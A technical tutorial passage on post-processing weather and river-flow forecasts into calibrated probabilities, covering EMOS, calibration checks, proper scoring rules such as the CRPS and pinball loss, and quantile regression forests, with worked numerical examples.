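# Post-processing forecasts into probabilities with quantile regression forests and related learners

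## What does post-processing do to a forecast, and how is the result judged?

Post-processing is the statistical correction of a forecast after the model that produced it has run. Weather services apply it to temperature, wind and rain, hydrologists to river flow, and energy companies to the output of wind and solar farms. The uncorrected forecast, called the raw forecast, comes from a base model, which is usually a simulation of physical processes. For example, a weather model steps the equations of the atmosphere forward in time, and a rainfall-runoff model converts the rain over a catchment (the land that drains to one point on a river) into flow. A statistical method, called the learner, uses an archive of past raw forecasts and the observations that followed them to estimate how the forecasts tend to err. It then uses these estimates to turn each new raw forecast into probabilities for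 the possible outcomes.

The simplest widely used learner has four coefficients. More flexible learners, such as the quantile regression forest, can use many inputs. The forest builds its probabilities from past outcomes in similar situations.

### Bias and too little spread

In spring 2000 the University of Washington used a five-member ensemble to forecast surface temperature over the Pacific Northwest two days ahead. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, made with slightly different starting conditions or model settings, and each forecast is a member. The university made its five members by running one weather model from five different estimates of the current state of the atmosphere.

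Five ensemble members, sorted by value, leave six slots for the observation: one below the lowest member, one above the highest, and four in between. If the observation behaved like a sixth member, it would land in each slot equally often, so the ensemble's range would contain it four times in six, or 66⅔% of the time. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) reports that the range contained the observation 28.7% of the time over 39 test days. The range averaged 2.55 kelvin, while the ensemble mean missed the observed temperature by 2.49 kelvin on average.

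Two faults contribute to this. One is bias, a systematic error in one direction, as when a model is always too cold in a certain valley. The other is too little spread. An ensemble with this fault is called underdispersed, meaning its members are closer to each other than to the observed value. Removing the bias does little to correct the spread. When Gneiting and colleagues corrected each member's temperature forecast separately, with a straight-line fit to the previous 40 days, the average error of the ensemble mean fell from 2.49 to 2.28 kelvin, but the ensemble's range still contained only 31.1% of the observations. For sea-level pressure, the same correction pulled the members closer together, which shrank the average range from 3.93 to 2.77 millibars and reduced the share of observations inside it from 53.9% to 40.7%.

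Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, measured how far the ensemble's spread fell short of its error in the pressure forecasts of January to June 2000. The typical error of the ensemble mean was 3.30 millibars and the typical spread was 2.13, a ratio of 1.55. They regard some underdispersion as unavoidable because an ensemble captures only some of the sources of uncertainty. For instance, varying the starting conditions does not capture errors that all members share because they run the same model.

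The problem persists after a quarter of a century of better models. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, examined wind forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) at 9,246 weather stations in autumn 2025. They used two 50-member ensembles, one from the centre's physics-based model and one from its new AI model. Both were strongly underdispersed and slightly biased. Both also had a worse CRPS (a score for whole distributions, defined below) than a baseline whose forecast was the last 50 wind speeds observed at the station. After post-processing, both ensembles beat that baseline significantly up to eleven days ahead. Part of the mismatch between raw forecasts and observations probably arises because a weather model forecasts for grid cells many kilometres across, while an anemometer measures the wind at one mast.

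### Quantiles and predictive distributions

A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes. Its cumulative distribution function $F(z)$ gives the probability that the outcome will be at most $z$. Reading the function backwards gives the quantiles: the quantile at level $\tau$ is the value

$$q_\tau = F^{-1}(\tau)$$

that the outcome stays below with probability $\tau$. If the 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's river flow is 10 cubic metres per second, flows should stay below 10 on nine such days out of ten. Two quantiles bound a prediction interval. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, for example, bound the central 80% interval. Many learners never write down $F$ at all and return a list of quantiles, which for most purposes serves as well.

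Raw forecasts commonly come in two forms, single values and ensembles. A rainfall-runoff model usually produces one number per day, so the learner has to get the whole width of the predictive distribution from the archive. An ensemble is already a rough distribution, and its spread is informative even where it is too small. In the Washington pressure forecasts, days on which the members disagreed more tended to have larger errors. The correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean was 0.33 for single forecasts and 0.52 for daily averages over the region.

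*A review of machine learning concepts and methods* (Papacharalampous and Tyralis, 2022) distinguishes between running a rainfall-runoff model in forecast mode, on forecast weather, and in simulation mode, on the weather that occurred. Much of the research on post-processing river models uses simulation mode, so its results leave out the error of the weather forecast. Distributions in operational forecasting should therefore be wider than these results suggest.

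### The two-stage procedure

The usual procedure splits the record into separate periods. Papacharalampous, Tyralis and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Hydrological Post-Processing at Scale*, applied it to 34 years of daily data from 511 catchments in the United States. Their base model was GR4J, a rainfall-runoff model with four parameters. They used 1980 to let the model's simulated water stores settle, and fitted the parameters for each catchment on 1981–1991. Then they ran the fitted model over 1992–2002 and recorded its daily output and error. On these data they trained each learner to predict 17 quantiles of the error, from level 0.005 to 0.995, given the model's output for the same day and for one to three days before. They tested the results on 2003–2013, which they had not used to fit the base model or train the learners.

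Getting from errors back to flows takes one addition. With $\hat y$ for the raw forecast, $y$ for the observation and $e = y - \hat y$ for the error,

$$q_\tau(y) = \hat y + q_\tau(e).$$

If the raw forecast is 8 and the 0.9 quantile of the error is 2, the 0.9 quantile of the flow is 10. Papacharalampous and colleagues subtract the error quantiles from the forecast, which amounts to defining the error as forecast minus flow. The 0.9 quantile of the flow then comes from the 0.1 quantile of the error.

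The learner is trained on a separate second period because a model's errors are usually smaller on the data used to fit it than on new data. A learner trained on the fitting years would underestimate the typical error and return intervals that are too narrow. Not every study keeps the periods apart. In *Multi-site learning for hydrological uncertainty prediction*, El Ouahabi, Bourgin and colleagues (2026) fitted their base model to 564 French catchments on the whole record from 1977 to 2021. They trained quantile regression forests on 1990–2004, tuned them on 2005–2009 and tested them on 2010–2021. The test years were new to the forests but not to the base model, so the scores may be somewhat better than they would be on years new to both. Comparisons between forests are less affected, since all the forests correct the same base-model errors. Because plain flow errors are skewed, El Ouahabi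 and colleagues instead modelled the logarithm of the ratio of observed to simulated flow, with a small offset to handle days of zero flow.

For a weather ensemble, the forecasting centre has already done the first stage, so the work starts with the archive, which can be a short moving window. Gneiting and colleagues refitted their correction every day on the most recent 40 days. For the pressure forecasts, they tested windows of 19 to 62 days. Errors fell sharply as the window grew to 30 days, stayed level up to about 45, and then rose slowly, presumably because the model's biases change with the season. Kocsis and Baran chose 60 days after 30-day windows gave unstable fits for forecasts more than ten days ahead. Learners with many more quantities to estimate usually train on a long fixed archive instead, so they adapt more slowly when the base model changes.

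### EMOS, the simple method to beat

Gneiting and colleagues introduced ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, in their 2005 paper, and it has been a standard benchmark ever since. EMOS replaces the ensemble with a single normal distribution:

$$y \sim \mathcal N\!\left(a + b\,\bar x,\;\; c + d\,S^2\right),$$

where $\bar x$ is the ensemble mean and $S^2$ the ensemble variance. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct the bias. The coefficients $c$ and $d$, neither of which may be negative, correct the spread. Suppose the archive yields $a = 1.5$, $b = 0.9$, $c = 2$ and $d = 1.5$, and today's members average 10 degrees with a variance of 1. The predictive distribution then has mean 10.5 and variance 3.5, so its standard deviation is about 1.9 degrees where the ensemble's was 1. If spread and error turn out to be unrelated in the archive, $d$ comes out near zero and the width stays the same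 from day to day.

This version suits ensembles whose members are interchangeable. When the members are distinct, as in the Washington ensemble, EMOS can give each its own weight, $a + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_mx_m$. Forcing equal weights on that ensemble made the scores up to 7% worse. Gneiting and colleagues chose the coefficients that minimise the average CRPS over the training days. With a target of 66⅔%, the resulting temperature intervals contained 68.6% of the observations. Maximum likelihood, the classical alternative, gave wider intervals that contained 72.7%.

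The correction can also narrow a forecast, as it did for the pressure forecast issued on 25 May 2000 for Hope Airport in British Columbia. The five members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, while the EMOS interval at the same nominal level ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9, about a third as wide. Over the preceding 40 days the ensemble's spread had predicted its error poorly, so the fitted $d$ was zero and the unusually wide range that day had no effect on the width of the corrected forecast. EMOS intervals were narrower than the raw range in 28% of the pressure forecasts.

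In these results from Gneiting and colleagues, though, the correction widened the forecasts on average. Coverage is the share of observations inside the interval, with a target of 66⅔%. A lower CRPS is better.

| Forecast | Temperature: coverage | Average width (K) | CRPS | Pressure: coverage | Average width (mb) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 | 2.07 | 53.9% | 3.93 | 1.61 |
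| Bias correction only | 31.1% | 2.44 | 1.89 | 40.7% | 2.77 | 1.66 |
| EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.61 | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.39 |

In an early ECMWF evaluation at European stations, the EMOS-corrected temperature forecast for day 6 scored about as well as the raw forecast for day 4, a gain of about two days of lead time. Improvements to the forecasting system itself typically gain about one day per decade.

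EMOS fixes the shape of the distribution in advance. A normal curve suits temperature and pressure but not rain, which is often exactly zero. For wind speed, Kocsis and Baran cut the normal distribution off at zero. The standard formula also uses only the ensemble's forecasts of the variable being predicted, so it cannot use humidity or cloud cover to correct a temperature forecast. More flexible learners lift these restrictions but need more data and computing, and the fair test is whether they forecast better than EMOS with its four coefficients.

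### Calibration and sharpness

A predictive distribution is harder to judge than a single-number forecast because the observation is one value, not a distribution. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the rule that most of the field follows, which is to maximise the sharpness of the forecasts subject to calibration. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events with a forecast probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is the narrowness of the distributions, and it can be measured without observations.

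The simplest check of calibration is coverage, as in the table above. A fuller check for an ensemble is the rank histogram, which shows how often the observation takes each rank among the ordered members over many forecasts. With five members, rank 1 means the observation fell below all of them and rank 6 means it fell above all of them. A calibrated ensemble gives a flat histogram. An ensemble that is too narrow (underdispersed) gives a U shape because too many observations fall outside its range, while one that is too wide gives a hump in the middle. Bias tilts the histogram into a triangle.

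The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the counterpart of the rank for a full predictive distribution. It is the value $F(y)$ of the cumulative distribution function at the observation. At Hope Airport the PIT was 0.28, meaning that EMOS had given a 28% chance to a pressure at or below the observed one. Over many calibrated forecasts the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is read like a rank histogram. The histogram also shows coverage. For example, the central 90% interval has the right coverage if 90% of the PIT values lie between 0.05 and 0.95.

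In Kocsis and Baran's raw wind forecasts, the U shape was pronounced for the first days and flattened with lead time as the ensemble widened. Post-processing greatly reduced the U shape and the tilt at every lead time they plotted, but did not remove them entirely.

A flat histogram is necessary but far from sufficient for a good forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery showed this with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds they drew a number $\mu$, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a standard normal distribution, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Four imaginary forecasters issued distributions. The ideal one knew $\mu$ and used the true distribution. The climatological one ignored $\mu$ and always gave the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused one knew $\mu$ but mixed in a second curve,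 shifted at random one unit up or down. The last, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who devised the example, handed each forecast at random to one of three students, one biased upwards, one biased downwards and one too uncertain.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
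| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four PIT histograms were essentially flat, and only the widths and the CRPS separated the four. Hamill's students are each wrong every time, but their errors cancel when the forecasts are pooled. Similarly, a good overall histogram can hide individual stations or seasons where the forecasts fail.

Coverage alone is even easier to game. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity contains every observation, so its coverage is 100%. That is only 5 percentage points from a 95% target, and many genuine forecasts miss by more. Width alone has the opposite problem, because an interval of zero width would score best.

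Average coverage and average width, even taken together, can still favor the wrong forecast. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose next value is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 steps. The interval built from the true quantiles at each step covered 95.01% of the outcomes and had an average width of 4.00. A second interval, designed to have the smallest possible average width at the correct coverage, covered 94.98% with an average width of only 3.79. The second interval looks better on these measures, but it is narrower on average because it shrinks to a single point when the uncertainty is greatest and uses the width at steps where less is needed to cover the outcome. The interval score, a penalty that combines width with the distance of the misses, ranked the three correctly: 9.55 for the true quantiles, 10.64 for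 the second interval, and 16.09 for a fixed interval that ignored the current state.

### Scoring quantiles and intervals

The basic score for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss, also known as the quantile score. With the error defined as observation minus quantile, $u = y - q$, the loss at level $\tau$ is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ (\tau - 1)\,u & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

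For a 0.9 quantile forecast of 10, an outcome of 12 is 2 above the forecast and gets a penalty of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An outcome of 7 is 3 below it and gets a penalty of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The penalty per unit is nine times as large above the forecast because outcomes above a 0.9 quantile should be rare. The error $u$ must be the observation minus the quantile. Papacharalampous and colleagues reverse this when they first define the score, which would give the outcome of 12 a penalty of 0.2, but the formula they use to grade their forecasts has the correct sign.

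The unequal penalties are exactly what makes the true quantile the best answer. Imagine raising the forecast $q$ by a tiny step. If the outcome lies above $q$, which happens with probability $1 - F(q)$, the loss falls by $\tau$ times the step. If it lies below, with probability $F(q)$, the loss rises by $1-\tau$ times the step. The gains and losses balance when

$$\tau\,\bigl(1 - F(q)\bigr) = (1-\tau)\,F(q), \qquad\text{that is, when } F(q) = \tau.$$

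The forecast with the smallest expected pinball loss is the $\tau$ quantile, so a learner can estimate that quantile directly by minimising the average pinball loss over the archive.

For a central prediction interval from $l$ to $h$ at level $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (h - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbb 1\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-h)\,\mathbb 1\{y>h\},$$

where $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The forecaster pays for the width every time, and pays a penalty in addition when the outcome falls outside, in proportion to the distance. For an 80% interval from 4 to 10, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the factor $2/\alpha$ is 10. An outcome of 7 costs 6, the width alone. An outcome of 12 costs 6 + 10 × 2 = 26. An infinite interval now has an infinite score.

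The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the interval's two endpoints, multiplied by $2/\alpha$. The interval from 4 to 10 consists of a 0.1 quantile at 4 and a 0.9 quantile at 10. For the outcome of 12, the two pinball losses are 0.8 and 1.8. Their sum, 2.6, multiplied by $2/\alpha = 10$, gives 26 again.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the entire predictive distribution:

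$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbb 1\{z \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

At each threshold $z$ the distribution gives a probability for the yes-or-no event that the outcome will be at most $z$. The integrand is the squared difference between that probability and what happened, 1 or 0, and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. An equivalent form, with $X$ and $X'$ two independent draws from the predictive distribution, is easier to compute for an ensemble:

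$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb E|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X - X'|.$$

For an ensemble with members at 4, 7 and 10 and an outcome of 12, the members' average distance from the outcome is 5, half the average distance between two draws from the ensemble is 1.33, and the CRPS is the difference, 3.67. A single forecast of 7 has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, 5. If the outcome is 7, the ensemble scores 0.67 and the single forecast scores 0, the best possible score. Spread makes the score slightly worse when the central forecast is right and improves it by more when the central forecast is far off. Because the CRPS is in the units of the observation and equals the absolute error for a single value, it can be used to compare a river model's single forecast with a full distribution.

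For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ the integral has a closed form, which is what makes EMOS quick to fit. With $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the standard normal distribution function and density,

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left\{ z\,[2\Phi(z) - 1] + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi} \right\}.$$

The EMOS forecast for Hope Airport had a mean of about 1009.6 millibars and a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the PIT value of 0.28 corresponds to an observation near 1008.2. The forecast's CRPS is about 0.9 millibars, compared with an absolute error of 1.4 for the mean alone.

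The CRPS and the pinball loss are two views of one quantity:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\bigl(y - F^{-1}(\tau)\bigr)\,d\tau.$$

The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. When a learner returns quantiles at evenly spaced levels, twice their average pinball loss therefore closely approximates the CRPS, and the approximation improves with more levels. The loss at each level is also worth reporting, because a forecast can be good at the 0.5 level and poor at 0.95, a level that matters to flood forecasters.

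### Proper scores and skill scores

The pinball loss, the interval score and the CRPS have in common that they are proper. A penalty $S(F, y)$ is proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows the distribution $G$ can expect no lower penalty from issuing some other distribution $F$:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim G}\,S(G,y) \;\le\; \mathbb E_{y\sim G}\,S(F,y)\quad\text{for all } F.$$

A score is strictly proper if every distribution other than $G$ has a higher expected penalty. Under a proper score, forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the CRPS to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler, and the wider theory to work in the 1970s on forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. The CRPS is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite mean. The pinball loss at one level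 is proper for that quantile and doesn't depend on the rest of the distribution. Coverage and width are not proper scores on their own, as Papacharalampous and Tyralis point out, but they help explain why one forecast has a better CRPS than another.

An improper score can look sensible and still favour an overconfident forecast. Gneiting and Raftery took the 16,015 Washington pressure forecasts, turned each ensemble into a normal distribution around its mean, and multiplied its standard deviation by a factor $r$. Since the ensemble was underdispersed, the best $r$ ought to be above 1. The CRPS was best at $r = 1.62$, close to the ratio of 1.55 between error and spread. They also tested the probability score, which some meteorologists had used to assess ensembles. It is the probability that the forecast placed within one millibar of the observation, and higher is better. It was best at $r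 = 0.02$, which amounts to stating a single value with near certainty. Tuning the forecasts by this score would have divided the standard deviation of an already overconfident ensemble by 50.

Proper scores can favour different forecasts. In the same experiment, the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the predictive density at the observation, was best at $r = 2.41$. Its penalty for a normal forecast grows with the square of the standardised error, while that of the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error, so the few days when the members nearly coincided and were all wrong had a large effect on the logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery prefer the CRPS for its robustness, but a score that penalises rare large misses less is also less informative about them.

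Raw scores are hard to compare between places. A station on a mild coast will have a lower CRPS than one in a mountain valley even if the valley's forecasts are the more skilful, simply because coastal temperatures vary less. Skill scores address this by measuring the improvement over a reference forecast for the same cases. For a penalty with a perfect value of 0,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\bar S}{\bar S_{\text{ref}}},$$

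where the bars denote averages. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the reference has 0, and a worse one is negative, as the raw ECMWF wind ensembles were against recent observations.

The measured improvement depends on the reference forecast. EMOS cut the CRPS of the Washington temperature forecasts by 22% relative to the raw ensemble but by 15% relative to the bias-corrected one. For pressure, the improvement was 14% over the raw ensemble and 58% over a climatological forecast, a normal distribution fitted to the observations of the previous 40 days. A skill score is in general improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the average in its denominator also depends on the outcomes. Forecasters may therefore gain by shading a forecast away from what they believe. For yes-or-no events this advantage fades as the number of independent forecasts grows,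 and Gneiting and Raftery suggest that the same may hold for other skill scores.

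## How does a quantile regression forest build a predictive distribution?

A quantile regression forest (QRF) builds its predictive distribution from the outcomes of past cases. Each case in the archive pairs predictor values, such as the raw forecast, the ensemble spread and the forecast humidity, with an outcome, which can be either the observation or the error of the raw forecast. For each new forecast, a large collection of decision trees gives weights to the archive cases that resemble it, and the weighted outcomes form the distribution. Unlike an EMOS distribution, it has no preset shape, so it can be lopsided, have two peaks, or put a third of its probability on exactly zero rain.

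### Regression trees and random forests

A regression tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the forecast humidity is at most 70%. The algorithm starts with all the cases in one group, or node. It tries each predictor at each possible threshold and keeps the split that most reduces the squared deviations of the outcomes from their group mean. If a node has $n$ cases and a split sends $n_L$ of them to the left and $n_R$ to the right, the reduction is

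$$\Delta = \sum_{\text{node}} (y_i-\bar y)^2 - \sum_{\text{left}} (y_i-\bar y_L)^2 - \sum_{\text{right}} (y_i-\bar y_R)^2 = \frac{n_L n_R}{n}\,(\bar y_L-\bar y_R)^2 .$$

The right-hand side depends only on the sizes of the two groups and the distance between their means.

Suppose a node holds four past forecasts whose errors were 2, 4, 5 and 7 degrees. Their squared deviations from the mean of 4.5 add up to 13. A split on humidity that separates {2, 4} from {5, 7} lowers this sum to 4, with deviations now measured from each group's own mean. A split on wind that separates {2, 5} from {4, 7} lowers it only to 9, so the algorithm splits on humidity. It then repeats the search within each group until the nodes reach a minimum size, and these final nodes are called leaves. Every new case ends in exactly one leaf, and an ordinary regression tree forecasts the mean outcome of the archive cases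 there. Because each split applies only to the cases in its node, a tree can represent interactions, such as a warm bias that appears only on clear nights with light wind.

Single trees are unstable, because a few different cases in the archive can change an early split and everything below it. A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, averages many trees and makes them differ in two ways. First, each tree grows on its own bootstrap sample of $n$ cases, drawn at random with replacement from an archive of $n$, which contains about 63% of the distinct cases. Second, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the predictors at each split, so that one strong predictor, usually the raw forecast itself, does not dominate the top of every tree. The cases missing from a tree's sample, its out-of-bag cases, can serve as a test set. In a weather archive, this test probably overestimates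 the forest's skill, since the sample often includes the days just before and after an out-of-bag day.

### From leaf means to a distribution

An ordinary forest keeps only the mean of each leaf. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, proposed keeping all the outcomes. The trees grow exactly as before. To forecast a new case with predictors $x$, the algorithm sends it down every tree. Let $L_b(x)$ be the leaf it reaches in tree $b$. The archive cases in that leaf share the tree's weight equally, and the forest averages these shares over its $B$ trees:

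$$w_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbb 1\{x_i\in L_b(x)\}}{\#\{j: x_j\in L_b(x)\}} .$$

The weights add up to 1. The predictive distribution gives each past outcome its weight, and the quantile at level $\tau$ is the smallest value at which the accumulated weight reaches $\tau$:

$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,\mathbb 1\{y_i\le y\},\qquad \hat q_\tau(x)=\min\{y:\hat F(y\mid x)\ge\tau\}.$$

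Suppose a forest of three trees is trained on past forecast errors (observation minus forecast, in degrees). A new case lands in leaves that hold the errors {2, 4}, {4, 5, 7} and {4, 5}. Equal numbers refer to the same past case. Each tree divides its weight equally among the errors in its leaf, so each error gets half of the weight in the first tree, a third in the second and half in the third.

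| Past error | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Weight (average) | Accumulated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.444 | 0.611 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.278 | 0.889 |
| 7 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.111 | 1.000 |

The accumulated weight passes 0.1 at an error of 2 and 0.5 at an error of 4. It reaches only 0.889 at 5, so the 0.9 quantile is 7. If the raw forecast is 20 degrees, the median becomes 24 and the 80% interval runs from 22 to 27. An ordinary forest with the same trees would return the single value 24.3, because the weighted mean error is 4.28. With only four error values, the weight accumulates in large steps, so the nominal 80% interval contains all of it. In a real archive, many more cases usually share the weight and the steps are smaller.

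The forest pools the weights before it computes the quantiles. If it instead took the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles within each leaf and averaged them over the trees, the lower ends would be 22, 24 and 24 degrees and the upper ends 24, 27 and 25. The averaged interval would run from 23.3 to 25.3 degrees, making it two degrees wide instead of five. A leaf with two or three cases gives extreme quantiles that lie too close to the centre, and averaging does not remove this bias. *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) makes the general point that averaging over trees removes noise but not bias, so for anything other than a mean it is better to use the forest to compute weights.

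Storing every outcome in every leaf takes a lot of memory, so software may store fewer. *Package {quantregForest}*, Meinshausen and Heinze's manual for an implementation in R, describes a table that stores one randomly chosen outcome per tree and node. On average over the random choices, each case gets the same weight as in the full formula. With 1,000 trees, the sampling noise in a stated probability of 10% is at most about one percentage point, but with 50 trees it can exceed four.

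### A search for similar past cases

Older methods for weighting past cases fix the measure of similarity in advance, for instance as the distance between their predictor values. With more than two or three predictors they often perform poorly, because hardly any past case is close to the new one on every predictor. A forest learns the measure from the archive. If the trees never split on a predictor, two cases that differ only in that predictor count as alike. Where the outcome changes quickly with a predictor, the trees split on it often, so a small difference is enough to separate two cases. Meinshausen tested this by adding a randomly shuffled copy of every predictor to five data sets, and the useless copies did little harm to the forest's performance.

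A QRF predicts by weighting the outcomes in its training data, so its quantiles cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes. If the forest is trained on forecast errors, this limit applies to the error, and the predicted temperature or flow can still fall outside its recorded range.

The weights do not depend on the quantile level, so one fitted forest supplies all quantiles, including levels not chosen before training. The quantiles also cannot cross. The accumulated weight never decreases as $y$ rises, so it has already reached 0.8 wherever it has reached 0.9. The 0.8 quantile, which is the smallest value at which the weight has reached 0.8, is therefore never above the 0.9 quantile. Growing a separate forest for each level could improve the forecasts marginally, according to Meinshausen, but it would take more computation and lose this guarantee.

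### Leaf size, predictors per split and number of trees

Leaf size sets the balance between sharpness and noise. If a single leaf holds the whole archive, the forest issues the same error distribution every day, which is calibrated on average but no sharper than a fixed correction. Smaller leaves hold cases more like the new one, so differences between situations add less to the spread and the distribution narrows. But they also hold fewer cases. If the ten cases in a leaf and the new case were draws from the same distribution, the new outcome would fall outside the range of the ten 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time, so one leaf of ten could not supply a calibrated 90% interval. Pooling over trees helps because different trees group the new case with different past cases. The effective number of cases, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, is a useful check. It is 3.2 in the example above, and quantiles at levels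 0.05 or 0.95 need many times that.

The number of predictors that each split may choose from determines how much the trees differ. With few candidates, many splits must use a weak predictor, so the leaves mix less similar cases and the distributions widen. With many candidates, the trees resemble each other and the weight concentrates on fewer cases. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, measures the overlap between two trees by the number of candidates they share at a given node, which averages $q^2/p$ if each split draws $q$ of $p$ predictors at random. With 80 predictors, drawing 27 gives about nine shared candidates and drawing 9 gives about one.

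More trees reduce noise but do not make up for a short archive. For an average over $B$ trees, O'Connell shows that

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\hat f_B(x)\bigr)=\frac{1}{B}\,\sigma^2+\frac{B-1}{B}\,C ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single tree's forecast and $C$ the covariance between the forecasts of two trees, both for fixed predictors in the archive. If $\sigma^2=1$ and $C=0.3$, ten trees give a variance of 0.37, a hundred give 0.307 and a thousand give 0.3007. The floor $C$ has two causes. Trees reuse the same outcomes: under bootstrap sampling, any given case is in both of two samples about 40% of the time. Trees also find similar splits because they describe the same relationship, and this happens even if they learn from separate halves of the archive. O'Connell proves that the floor is above zero for any finite archive under very mild conditions. In a simulation with 400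 cases and 10 predictors, the variance levelled off within 1.3% of a separate estimate of the floor.

O'Connell's analysis concerns forecasts of the mean, but the identity requires only that all trees come from the same random procedure. It therefore also holds for a QRF's probability at any fixed threshold, which is likewise an average over trees. Growing more trees thus makes the quantiles more stable, up to a point, and its only drawback is computing time. Giving each tree a smaller share of the cases lowers $C$ but makes the trees coarser, which reduces sharpness just as larger leaves do.

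Meinshausen used 1,000 trees, a third of the predictors at each split and more than ten cases per node, and found that changing the node size made little difference. In *Distributional Regression Forests for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasting in Complex Terrain*, Schlosser, Hothorn and colleagues (2018) used 100 trees, a third of the predictors at each split and at least 20 cases per leaf for a related kind of forest. These settings are reasonable starting points, but forecasters should choose the leaf size by comparing the pinball loss or CRPS on later years of their own archive.

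### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Meinshausen proved that QRF is consistent: as the number of archive cases grows without limit, the estimated distribution function converges to the true one at every threshold $y$ at once, for any given $x$. The proof assumes independent cases and five further conditions:

- The predictors have a joint density that stays between two positive constants over their whole range.
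- The largest leaf holds a vanishing share of the archive, while the smallest leaf still grows without limit.
- At every node each predictor has at least some fixed chance of supplying the split, and each side of a split receives at least a fixed share of the cases.
- The true distribution changes gradually with the predictors, at a bounded rate.
- The true distribution function rises strictly with $y$.

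The argument splits the error into two parts. The first is noise, which averages out because the leaves contain more and more cases, spreading the weight so that $\sum_i w_i^2$ goes to zero. The second is the difference between the distribution of the cases in the leaves and that of the new case, which vanishes because the leaves cover a smaller and smaller range of every predictor.

Post-processing rarely satisfies these conditions exactly. Consecutive days are not independent. An ensemble's mean never exceeds its maximum, so if a forest uses both as predictors, their joint density is zero in some regions. The proof also relies on the outcomes' PIT values being spread evenly between 0 and 1, which fails for daily rain because many days have exactly zero. Forests ordinarily split on the best of several candidates, which does not guarantee every predictor a fixed chance of being chosen. The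 method may still work in these settings, but the theorem does not cover them.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, which Meinshausen acknowledges, and it holds for any number of trees, although in practice a single tree does much worse than a large forest. Nakamura and Shiraishi (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests*, supply a rate for a modified forest. Each tree uses a random subsample of $s$ cases, one half to choose the splits and the other half to fill the leaves, a design known as honesty. The error of a quantile is then of order $\sqrt{s/n}$ plus a term for the width of the leaves, and that term shrinks more slowly the more predictors there are. The variance of the estimated quantile is proportional to

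$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{f(q_\tau)^2},$$

where $f(q_\tau)$ is the density of the outcome at the quantile. In the tails the density is small. For a normal distribution the formula makes the variance at the 0.99 level about nine times that at the median, so the forest needs roughly nine times as many similar cases to estimate both equally well.

Prediction intervals can be well off when the sample is small. Meinshausen measured how often a 95% interval contained the outcome on five standard data sets, including Boston house prices and ozone levels. Coverage was 90.2% on the smallest, petrol consumption by American state, with 51 cases. On the other four it was between 96.5% and 98.6%. One would expect this excess over 95% if the leaves mix cases that are not quite alike.

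### When only the spread changes

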